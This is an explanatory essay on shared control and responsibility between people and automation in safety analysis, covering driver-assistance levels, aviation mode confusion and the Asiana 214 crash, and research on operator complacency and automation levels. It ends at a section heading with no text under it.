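# Shared control and shared responsibility between people and automation in safety analysis

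## Control, responsibility and the purpose of safety analysis

A person and an automated system often share control of a machine. Many cars now on sale have one feature that keeps the car in its lane and another that keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver must watch the road and step in if either feature goes wrong. Suppose such a car follows a badly worn lane marking into a barrier. It is hard to say whether the software or the driver controlled the car, because the software was turning the wheel but the driver could have turned it back. It is even harder to say who is responsible, because people use that word for several different things. The same problems arise in aircraft, ships and chemical plants. Safety engineers care about them because this kind of accident can happen without a breakdown, when the software steers exactly as its designers specified and the driver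 glances away for a moment.

### The feedback loop

Engineers describe control as a feedback loop, and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson sets out the standard version in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). A controller, which may be a person or a machine, acts on a process to keep it within limits. Sensors return feedback about the process. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which is its estimate of the process's current state, and then uses the model to choose its next control action. A person's process model is a mental model, while a software controller's may be only the values of a few variables.

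In the car, a camera measures where the lane markings are, the software estimates how far the car has drifted from the centre, a motor turns the steering, and the camera detects the result. The driver controls the same car through a second loop, using their eyes as sensors. The driver's job is harder in one respect, because they need a mental model of both the road and the software to catch the software's mistakes.

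A controller with a wrong process model can take an action that would suit the state it assumes but is dangerous in the real one. The model may be wrong from the start because of poor training or a software flaw, or the feedback may be incorrect, late or missing. Leveson's main example is the reactor that exploded in 2014 at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, although no physical safety device had failed beforehand. Operators were restarting the reactor after a maintenance stop and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone, including the designers, believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Earlier tests had shown no reaction, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The warming set off reactions that produced gas, and the pressure rose. An automatic protection system then shut the gas discharge, as designed,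 to keep liquid out of the flare, and this trapped the gas. Meanwhile, the operators thought the reactor was starting up too slowly and added heat. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and the reactor had too few sensors to detect the hot spots.

Leveson adds three management terms to the control loop. Responsibility belongs to the controller, authority consists of the control actions it can take, and accountability depends at least partly on feedback. The loop can therefore be used to check whether a person is able to carry out a safety duty. Management at Moerdijk seems to have relied on the operators to notice anything strange and stop the process. The operators had the authority to do so, through manual trip switches, but lacked the information and training to tell when they should. Alarms did sound, but the operators expected alarms during a start-up.

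### Sharing, trading and supervising

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished shared control from traded control, and researchers still use the distinction. In shared control, the person and the automation work on the same task at the same time, as when a steering wheel pushes gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver also turns it. In traded control, they work on the same task at different times, as when adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead, holds the speed until the driver takes over.

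Ferrell and Sheridan introduced supervisory control in 1967 for a robot that a person operates from a distance. The robot achieves some goals by itself, while the person sets those goals, monitors the robot and intervenes. A pilot who enters a new altitude into the autopilot and watches the aircraft climb is also using supervisory control. Supervisory and traded control overlap a good deal, because the person usually supervises while the automation has control.

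The car from the opening can combine these arrangements. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes a driver who uses a guiding steering wheel together with adaptive cruise control. This driver shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed. If the car also lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, the driver trades control of the steering too and supervises both. We therefore have to identify who controls the car separately for each task, and the answer can change during a trip.

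Writers often use "shared control" for any imperfect automation that needs a human, but de Winter and colleagues object that many of these cases are traded control. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) gives a stricter definition, in which both parties must act together in one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone in ideal circumstances. This excludes a lane departure warning, which only informs the driver, and the computer that stabilises an otherwise unflyable military aircraft, a task no pilot could do unaided.

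A driver who shares control through a guiding steering wheel feels each correction as it happens, whereas a driver supervising the automation has to look to find out. Abbink and colleagues favour shared control but concede that researchers lack solid evidence that it is safer than supervision, partly because they have mostly compared it with manual driving.

### Who must watch the road

Carmakers and regulators instead use the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or intervene briefly, for example with emergency braking. Level 1 adds continuous help with either steering or speed, and level 2 with both. A level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions but needs a person who can take over on request. A level 4 system drives by itself within a limited area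 or set of conditions and doesn't need a person to take over. A level 5 system does the same without those limits.

The important changes for safety come between levels 2, 3 and 4. The car in the opening example is at level 2, where the driver must watch the road the whole time. According to a chart from SAE International (2021), the person is driving even with both feet off the pedals and without steering. At level 3, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, the person has no obligation to monitor the road or supervise the feature, but must always be available to resume driving. At level 4, nobody in the car has to watch or stand by.

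The levels also differ in what happens after a failure. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives a typical sequence for each level. At level 3, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits; if the person doesn't, the car may take a crude measure such as stopping in its lane. At level 4, the system itself brings the car to a minimal risk condition, even after a complete loss of power.

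In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a "role" is the part that the design expects someone to play, whatever that person does. A driver who stops watching while adaptive cruise control is on "still has the role of driver". The taxonomy's levels of driving automation therefore specify who should be watching, but they don't show whether that person is doing so.

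Many drivers don't know what their car requires of them. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey taken before the first level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. It also points out that a hands-off level 2 system, which requires constant attention, is hard for a driver to tell from a level 3 system, which does not. SAE states that its levels are categories, but people still read them as steps in a progression. The levels are also of little use for understanding shared control, because they classify features by whether the driver or the system performs each part of the driving and leave out how the two interact.

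### What a hazard analysis produces

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards and their possible causes, carried out before an accident. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss, such as death or injury, if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, a car leaving its lane while nobody corrects it is a hazard. It may do no harm on an empty road, but it may kill someone if the car is next to a barrier. Analysts look for the causes of each hazard, such as the camera mistaking a seam in the asphalt for a lane marking, or the steering feature switching itself off while the driver believes it is still on. They then use these causes to derive safety requirements, for instance that the feature must sound an alert a stated number of seconds before it stops steering. Engineers can build and test that alert, but if they write a requirement that the driver must watch the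 road, they have no comparable way to ensure that the driver does.

Most safety analysis in industry uses three conventional methods. Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from each component, lists the ways it can fail, and traces the effects. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design section by section and applies guide words such as "no" or "more" to quantities like flow and pressure to look for dangerous deviations.

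Leveson argues that the traditional tools assume accidents come from failed components, including human error, or from deviations that make components fail, and that this assumption fits modern systems badly. Software does not wear out, and it contributes to accidents mostly by doing what its developers intended in a situation they had not foreseen. Leveson has a stake in the argument as a proponent of a rival method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The Moerdijk explosion nevertheless supports her main point. The protection system that shut the gas in worked, so a search for broken parts alone would have missed it.

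### Senses of responsibility

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain, reprinted in Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, to show how many meanings "responsible" has. The captain's role made him responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacity to answer for them. He held the winter storms responsible. Criminal and civil courts found him responsible, meaning liable, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.

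Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) restate these senses for engineers in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They take capacity for granted and concentrate on the other four. They borrow a test for causal responsibility from legal theory, in which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Under this test, an event can have many causes, and they need not be people.

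If the driver in the barrier crash was reading a message, then the worn marking, the steering command and the driver's inattention all pass the causal test, because the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. Role responsibility divides differently, because watching the road was the driver's duty and staying in the lane was the software's task. According to Porter and colleagues, an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, so nobody can blame it or sue it.

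Legal liability may fall on yet another party. Johnson gives the example of a company that must pay for harm from a defective product although it did everything possible to make the product safe. She presents this as liability without any causal connection, which seems wrong, since the defect caused the harm and the company is merely not at fault. Vicarious responsibility fits her description better. According to *What's my role?* (2024), a person can bear it without having contributed to the outcome, as an employer may for an employee's driving. This also counts against Porter and colleagues' claim that legal liability requires causal responsibility.

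Moral responsibility is the kind most sensitive to small changes in the story. If the driver had a heart attack just before the crash, the failure to steer is still a cause, but the driver is not to blame because they were unable to steer. The driver might instead have been healthy and attentive, with the car swerving half a second before it hit the barrier. Johnson's conditions for blame are capacity, a breach such as failing to perform a role, and a causal link to the harm. If applied mechanically, these conditions could still make this driver blameworthy, because the driver's role was to prevent such a crash. Porter and colleagues, however, hold that a role responsibility should be practically achievable given the person's capabilities and support, and they name instantaneous takeover from an automated vehicle as an unrealistic demand. On their view, the mistake lies with whoever assigned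 the duty.

### Preventing accidents and assigning blame

People trace responsibility after an accident for two reasons, to improve future outcomes and to secure justice and compensation for victims. These purposes call for different inquiries. To assign blame, investigators examine one past event, compare someone's conduct with a standard, and can stop when they find a breach. Hazard analysts have to consider every trip the car will make with every kind of driver, and they look for any condition in the causal set that somebody could remove. The most useful condition to remove may have nothing to do with the most blameworthy person. Even if the driver was reading a message, repainting the road would still have prevented the crash.

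Road safety research took decades to separate preventing accidents from blaming drivers. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, recounts that researchers in the 1920s tried to identify and punish the "accident prone driver", and that researchers were still putting significant effort into the idea in the 1960s. She cites Israeli figures for 1983 to 2004, in which 82.6% of the drivers who had accidents had only one, and concludes that the idea is unfounded. The figures show that taking drivers with repeated accidents off the road would have prevented only a minority of the accidents, though they don't quite prove that no driver is worse than another. In her account, progress came from work by Haddon, Suchman and Klein that broke an accident into phases and contributing factors, which gave engineers something to change other than the driver.

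The operators at Moerdijk seem at fault in hindsight. They raised the heat when it was already too high, did not respond to alarms and followed faulty instructions. Leveson complains that most accident reports call such actions human failures and stop there, although she credits the Dutch investigators with going further. A report that stopped there would lead the plant to replace or retrain the crew, and the next crew would have the same displays, which did not show how fast the temperature was rising.

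Under SAE's definition of a role, an inattentive driver is still the driver. This may help a court decide who was at fault, but it doesn't help a hazard analyst, because it doesn't make the driver pay attention. The analyst has to expect that some drivers will stop watching, and then find out what would bring their attention back in time, or what the car could do if that fails.

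## Automation surprises and mode confusion

An operator can watch automation closely and still expect the wrong thing. Most automation has several modes, and its response to an input depends on which one is active. Mode awareness means knowing the current mode and what the automation will do next. A driver who thinks the steering feature is on after it has switched itself off lacks mode awareness. When the car fails to follow the next bend, the driver experiences an automation surprise. The term also covers automation that does something its operator did not expect. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings set out the standard account in the 1990s from their work on airline cockpits, and most of the evidence still comes from aviation.

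### How a surprise develops

An automation surprise begins when something, such as a pilot's mistaken entry or a sensor reading, changes what the automation is set up to do. The cockpit displays the new setting, but often only as a short code or as a number on a page that isn't open. The pilot's mental model therefore goes out of date, and the pilot still expects the old behaviour. Nothing seems wrong until the aircraft does something odd, such as climbing through the altitude where it should have levelled off. According to Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. By then they may have little time to recover.

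Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give an example from a Boeing 737 crew in which every component worked. Air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did, but left the old cruise altitude in the flight management system, the computer that pilots program with the route, altitudes and speeds. When the aircraft reached the point where its displays showed the descent beginning, it stayed level. The airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which triggered an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

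### Mode changes that nobody commanded

Pilots command many mode changes themselves, usually by pressing a button. The automation makes others when the aircraft reaches a target, such as the altitude where it should level off, or when it has to keep the aircraft within safe limits. For example, a pilot of the 737-300 can select a climb rate so high that the aircraft loses too much speed. The automation then stops following the selected rate and switches to a mode that protects the airspeed, and the climb rate may change sharply although nobody has touched the controls.

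Pilots can also make mistakes with changes they command themselves. In a simulator experiment by Sarter and Woods, five of six pilots finishing their training on the 737-300 at least once entered a new target and then forgot to engage a mode that would use it. Only two of 14 experienced pilots did the same. But pilots who have just pressed a button have a reason to check the result that they lack when a change is automatic.

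Some changes fall between these two kinds. A pilot may move a control for one purpose and change the mode as a side effect, because of how the system's logic treats that input. Woods and Sarter group these changes with the automatic ones as "indirect mode changes" and consider indirect changes a major cause of breakdowns between pilots and automation.

### What pilots know and what they notice

Sarter and Woods first studied the flight management system by sending a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 45% agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand. The pilots also described particular incidents. Of these, 28 involved mode changes they had not commanded, and 38 concerned the logic of vertical navigation, the function that calculates and flies climbs and descents. Because only about 15% of the pilots replied, the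 survey is better evidence of what kinds of trouble pilots had than of how many had it. The researchers then watched ten crews in 15 training sessions and saw the same difficulties.

In the simulator experiment, 20 pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor in the other seat. Most managed the routine tasks. Problems arose in unusual situations that the researchers had built into the flight. Just before take-off, they asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers to take-off power below 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the step of disconnecting it. Later, the researchers cut the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots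 took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which the indicator had disappeared. These figures describe the knowledge of individual pilots, and in a real crew a second pilot might catch the error.

Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, found that mode errors and automation surprises still occurred in the next generation of aircraft. They ran a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, then one of the most automated airliners. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. They thought this might be because the A320's systems acted more independently and affected one another more.

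This evidence does not show whether pilots failed to look at the mode display or looked and misunderstood it. To investigate, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in 2007 tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude far more than the mode indications, and they often missed automatic mode changes. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe one test in which the experimenters put the aircraft into a cruise mode that would keep it from descending at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked directly at the mode indication but did not act. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend could not explain why.

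Pilots' own accounts are consistent with this, at least after an interruption. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) published answers from 276 pilots at a US airline. When a new route from air traffic control required reprogramming, 62% said they checked the navigation mode at least 86% of the time. After an interruption such as a cabin problem, only 20% said they checked the automation mode that often, and 13% said they checked it 15% of the time or less. Pilots may well overstate how often they make checks they know they should make, so the true rates could be lower.

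Experience does not seem to fill the gaps in pilots' understanding of automation. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had surprised a crew, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. In the easiest event, an aircraft overshot its approach course after a sharp turn, which can also happen in manual flight. For that event, 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations, compared with 21% for a missed altitude restriction under vertical navigation. Neither flying hours nor the source of a pilot's automation training predicted who would do well.

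### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by Asiana Airlines struck the seawall short of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people aboard died. The weather was clear, but the runway's glideslope signal was out of service, so the crew were making a visual approach. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach.

About five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, in which the autopilot flies towards the altitude in a selector window. The crew had set that window to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

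As a side effect, pulling back the levers put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and no longer controls airspeed. The mode indication changed to HOLD, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The pilot flying expected the autothrottle to maintain a safe speed. This expectation had some basis, because the 777's autothrottle can engage by itself when the aircraft gets too slow, but it does not do so in HOLD. With the engines at idle, the speed fell from the intended 137 knots to just over 100. By the time the crew tried to abandon the landing, the aircraft was less than 100 feet up and could no longer climb away in time.

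The accident follows the usual steps closely. An indirect mode change appeared on the display as one word, the pilot expected automatic speed control because of a faulty mental model, and the error became visible in the aircraft's speed. But mode confusion is only part of the explanation, because the falling airspeed was in front of the pilots the whole time and they had full authority to push the levers forward. The NTSB's probable cause includes the crew's poor management of the descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing, as well as the unintended loss of automatic speed control. Among the contributing factors, it listed the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. People can monitor automation badly even when the information is in view, and the reasons for this are a separate problem from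 whether they understand its modes.

### Searching for mismatches before an accident

Because these mismatches follow from the rules of the automation, analysts can look for them at the design stage. John Rushby, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed ways to do this. The analyst describes the automation as a state machine, a list of states with rules for how each event moves it from one state to another. A second state machine represents the operator's mental model. The analyst feeds the same events to both and looks for a point where their next states don't match.

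In one event from the questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues, an aircraft is about to level off when air traffic control assigns a different altitude. The pilot enters it, but the autopilot has already begun to capture the old altitude and does not respond to the new entry. Only 49% of pilots gave consistently acceptable explanations.

Take a simplified autopilot with three modes:

- In Climb, the aircraft climbs towards a target altitude, and turning the altitude dial changes the target.
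- When the aircraft comes within 800 feet of the target, the autopilot enters Capture by itself. Turning the dial now changes the number in the window but leaves the target alone.
- At the target, the autopilot enters Hold and the aircraft flies level.

Suppose the pilot's mental model has only two modes, Climb and Hold. In this model, the aircraft always levels off at the altitude shown in the window. The table shows the successive states of the model and the actual aircraft, starting from a climb towards 10,000 feet.

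| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Climb begins | Climb, target 10,000 ft | Climb, target 10,000 ft |
| Aircraft passes 9,200 ft | Capture, target 10,000 ft | Climb, target 10,000 ft |
| Pilot dials 9,500 ft while passing 9,300 ft | Capture, target 10,000 ft | Climb, target 9,500 ft |
| Aircraft passes 9,500 ft | Capture, still climbing | Hold, level at 9,500 ft |

At 9,200 feet the aircraft is not in the mode the pilot thinks it is, but both modes would produce the same flight path, so the difference is still harmless. It becomes dangerous when the pilot turns the dial, because the target the pilot expects then differs from the actual one. The pilot cannot tell this from the aircraft's movement until 200 feet later. If the pilot had dialled 9,500 at 8,000 feet, both targets would have changed and nothing would have gone wrong. A test pilot could therefore try the dial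 many times early in the climb and never find the problem.

This example is small enough to check by hand. For real systems, which may have more than 20 modes, Rushby used a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. He applied it to a surprise from a simulator session, in which an MD-88 airliner climbed through its assigned altitude after the pilot adjusted the climb during capture. The checker found the sequence of events that led to the surprise. An analyst can also use the checker to test a repair. In the first example, the designer could make the dial work during Capture, then run the checker again to see whether the disagreement was gone.

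Training is a less reliable fix, because a pilot who has learned all three modes still cannot predict the effect of the dial without knowing whether Capture has begun. Degani and Heymann therefore include the display in the analysis and check whether it gives the operator enough information to keep track of the machine. They also look for two other kinds of mismatch, in which the operator either doesn't know about an available action or expects an unavailable one to work. Both occurred in the 1993 experiment, when researchers asked 20 pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode late in the descent. Seven didn't know any way to do it, and six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work.

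The search covers every state, but only for the mental model the analyst supplies. Pilots' explanations of the same event vary so much that no single model can represent them all. An analyst can repeat the search with several models, perhaps one from the manual and others from interviews. The method can prove that a given misunderstanding leads to a mismatch, but it cannot estimate how many pilots have that misunderstanding or whether they would notice the mismatch in time.

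### Is poor feedback the real problem?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that inappropriate feedback was the real cause of accidents that people blamed on "over-automation". One of his cases was a Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it no longer could, and the aircraft then rolled and dived. A human copilot holding the controls would probably have remarked early on that the aircraft kept pulling to one side. In Norman's view, automation causes trouble when it can take over a task but does not keep people informed as a colleague would.

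Much of the evidence supports him. Crews tend to discover mode problems from the aircraft's behaviour, which suggests that the displays do little to reveal them. In the 1993 experiment, for example, the display the pilots were watching showed the glideslope failure only by removing symbols, and the one warning flag appeared on a standby instrument. But the pilots' answers to the take-off question in the same experiment are harder to explain as a display problem, because the researchers asked it before the aircraft had moved and most pilots did not know how the autothrottle worked.

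Either poor feedback or a lack of knowledge could explain why nine pilots looked at the wrong cruise mode and did nothing. The information was on the display and they looked at it, so perhaps they lacked knowledge. Woods and Sarter would reply that displaying data is not enough to give feedback, because a pilot who sees a mode code still has to work out that the aircraft won't descend. They also point out that poor feedback stops pilots from discovering their misconceptions, so it may partly cause the gaps in knowledge. This is plausible, but it makes Norman's claim hard to test, because almost any misunderstanding can then count as a feedback failure. A fair test would compare pilots using the same automation with different displays, which none of these experiments did.

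The second half of Norman's claim, that the amount of automation is not to blame, has weaker support. Woods and Sarter find that surprises are most likely when weak feedback combines with gaps in the user's mental model and with automation that acts without an immediate command. So automation that acted alone less often would reduce the risk even with the same displays. The A320 results tentatively support this. Woods and Sarter recommend simplifying modes as well as improving feedback. They want feedback that draws attention to mode changes, shows what should happen next, and warns when the automation is having trouble controlling the aircraft. They advise against simply adding alarms, which would distract crews at the worst moments.

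Researchers also disagree about whether the cause lies with the individual pilot. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) used a field survey to compare an explanation based on one person's thinking with one based on how people and their equipment together make sense of a situation. The second explanation fitted the pilots' accounts well. If it is right, telling pilots to monitor more carefully will do little without changes to the equipment they monitor.

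### How common surprises still are

Automation surprises were a factor in 23% of the accidents and 45% of the incidents reviewed in a 2013 report published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to *Automation Surprise*, an aviation news summary from Avi-Go. Because these percentages cover only accidents and incidents, they do not show how often surprises happen in ordinary flying.

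Surveys give a better idea of how often these events happen, though they depend on memory. Avi-Go also reports a survey in which 145 airline pilots averaged about two mode confusions a year each. Vertical navigation was the main source, as Sarter and Woods had found in the early 1990s. In another survey, 200 Dutch airline pilots reported about three automation surprises a year each. This figure may be higher because automation surprise is a broader category than mode confusion. Fewer than 10% of the Dutch cases that researchers reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state.

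## Why a person who only monitors is a weak safeguard

The crew of the Asiana flight did not react in time to a falling airspeed that was in plain view. Many systems depend on a person in this position, who has little to do while the automation works but must notice when it goes wrong and take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why such a person is likely to fail. She was writing mainly about process plants, but researchers who study cockpits and cars still cite her argument.

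### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are usually monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people were never good at monitoring and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make it swing around the target. Knowing how much to adjust and when is a skill that fades without practice, so an expert who has only been watching may control the process like a beginner. They also can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a plant fault or their own corrections. Operators usually have to take over because something is already wrong,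 so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

Operators also need knowledge to diagnose the fault. They acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily when they rarely use it. In 1983 former manual operators were running many automated plants, and Bainbridge reported concern that the next generation would not have their skills. Even an expert needs time to learn the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who must suddenly take over from automation doesn't have that time.

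Monitoring is harder than it looks. Automation can hide a developing fault by correcting for it, as the autopilot did on a Boeing 747 that was losing engine power. Companies also often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That seems too strong for some systems, since a driver can see that a car is heading for a barrier without knowing how its software finds the lane. But a driver who judges the software only by where the car goes will discover its mistakes late.

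Bainbridge's paper is an argument and does not measure how quickly skills fade. It describes several processes that develop at different speeds and need different remedies, and researchers have since studied them separately.

| Mechanism | What the person loses | When it develops | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling vigilance | The ability to keep watching for a rare event | Within about half an hour | Alarms |
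| Complacency | The habit of checking automation that seems dependable | Within 10 to 20 minutes in experiments | Fewer competing tasks |
| Loss of situation awareness | Knowledge of what is happening now and what will happen next | When the person stops working on the task | Leaving some decisions to the person |
| Loss of skill | The ability to control the process or diagnose a fault | Over long periods without practice | Regular manual control or simulator training |

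### Vigilance and complacency

Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Basic monitoring therefore has to be left to alarms, though someone must still notice if the alarm system fails. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but this did not solve the problem because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

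A complacent person may be alert but busy with another task. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested this with 24 adults on a simple computer flight simulation. The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks. Meanwhile, an automatic system watched four meters for malfunctions and corrected the ones it detected. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press a key. The green "OK" light stayed on, so the pointer was the only sign of the fault.

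Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half of the participants, the system's reliability was constant, and it caught 14 malfunctions in every block for some of them and nine for the others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. The two groups detected the malfunctions that the system missed about equally well in the first block, but from the second block onwards the constant-reliability group did significantly worse. The group with changing reliability was soon catching more than 80% of the system's misses. When the researchers switched the system off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

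The instructions can't explain the difference between the groups, because Parasuraman and colleagues had told both to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, since the meters were automated. Those instructions did make it partly sensible to neglect the meters. More surprisingly, whether the constant system caught 14 malfunctions or nine made no significant difference. People seem to have stopped checking because the automation was predictable, even when it was poor at catching malfunctions.

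Complacency also depended on having other work to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people worked through four half-hour sessions, and the difference in failure detection between constant and changing reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently under either condition. This suggests that a person who only watches can manage for a while, and that other tasks bring the problem on sooner. It doesn't contradict the research on vigilance, because the sessions were short and malfunctions were frequent.

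Even the better system in the 1992 experiment missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, whereas many real systems work for months without a failure. The researchers suggested that complacency could still limit performance at reliabilities above 99%. They did not test this, but it is plausible because rarer failures give people even less reason to check. The result is awkward for designers, who want consistent automation. Making it fail now and then to keep people alert is not a good solution because, as Bainbridge warned, operators would stop trusting it.

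### Losing track of the situation

A person can keep looking at a task and still lose track of it. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored knowledge, and then made the program fail. After the failure, people took longer to make decisions if they had been out of the loop, with the program deciding for them. They also had lower situation awareness, which Endsley and Kiris thought was most likely because they had gone from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the answer. People who had kept an intermediate amount of control lost less awareness.

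If this explanation is right, better displays can only partly replace involvement in the task. A driver who is steering has to use the position of the lane markings several times a second, whereas one who is supervising can see the same markings without using them.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, to examine whether people cope worse with a failure the more the automation normally does for them. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages or did more within one stage. In a hospital, for example, a system that recommends a treatment is more automated than one that only points out abnormal symptoms.

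Because few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, the researchers calculated a rank correlation for each one. It would be +1 if more automation always went with better performance, −1 if it always went with worse performance, and 0 if there was no relationship. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves, and −0.29 for situation awareness. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, comparing it to tall trees, which fall harder.

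Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and four of them did not find that performance got worse with more automation. The ranks also don't show how much worse people performed. The meta-analysis found a much stronger relationship, −0.90, in experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose the action. This fits the idea that people stay aware by making decisions. But the breakdown results behind that figure came from only two experiments, so it is a weak basis for a design rule.

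### Does the pattern hold for experts?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning study automation in nuclear control rooms, and they doubt that the lumberjack effect applies there. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four results showed no consistent pattern. They accept that the model may predict how people do simple tasks they can learn in a few hours, but they don't think designers should apply it to complex work.

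In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews as they carried out procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant with different amounts of computer support. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures or reduce their workload, and their situation awareness went up.

Earlier studies from the same research programme had mixed value as evidence. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) described a 2009 study in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for operators who had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. In another experiment,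 automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming the response to failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 experiment was not a proper test. Their main objection was that the automation had not failed. A valve in the plant had failed to close, but the computer support kept working, and working support may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the experiment had only eight crews, too few to show that an effect is absent, and no measure of routine performance. In the situation awareness test, operators reported which plant measurements were important, not what the measurements were. The operators' ratings of how far they felt out of the loop also fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder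 They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The objection about the valve is only partly convincing. In real plants, people often have to deal with a fault in the process while the automation carries on, as the operators at Moerdijk did. An experiment on this situation is therefore useful, but it doesn't show what would happen if the computer gave wrong instructions. The objections about the number of crews and the awareness test are harder to answer. All the scenarios also involved a stuck valve, so the later ones can hardly have surprised anyone, and the crews had no competing tasks to distract them.

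There is decent evidence that more automation makes failures harder for novices to handle in laboratory tasks, and no good evidence either way for expert crews. Drivers are more like the novices than the expert crews. Most have no special training in supervising automation, many have a phone within reach, and the failure they must correct is often in the automation itself.

### What drivers do when the car steers

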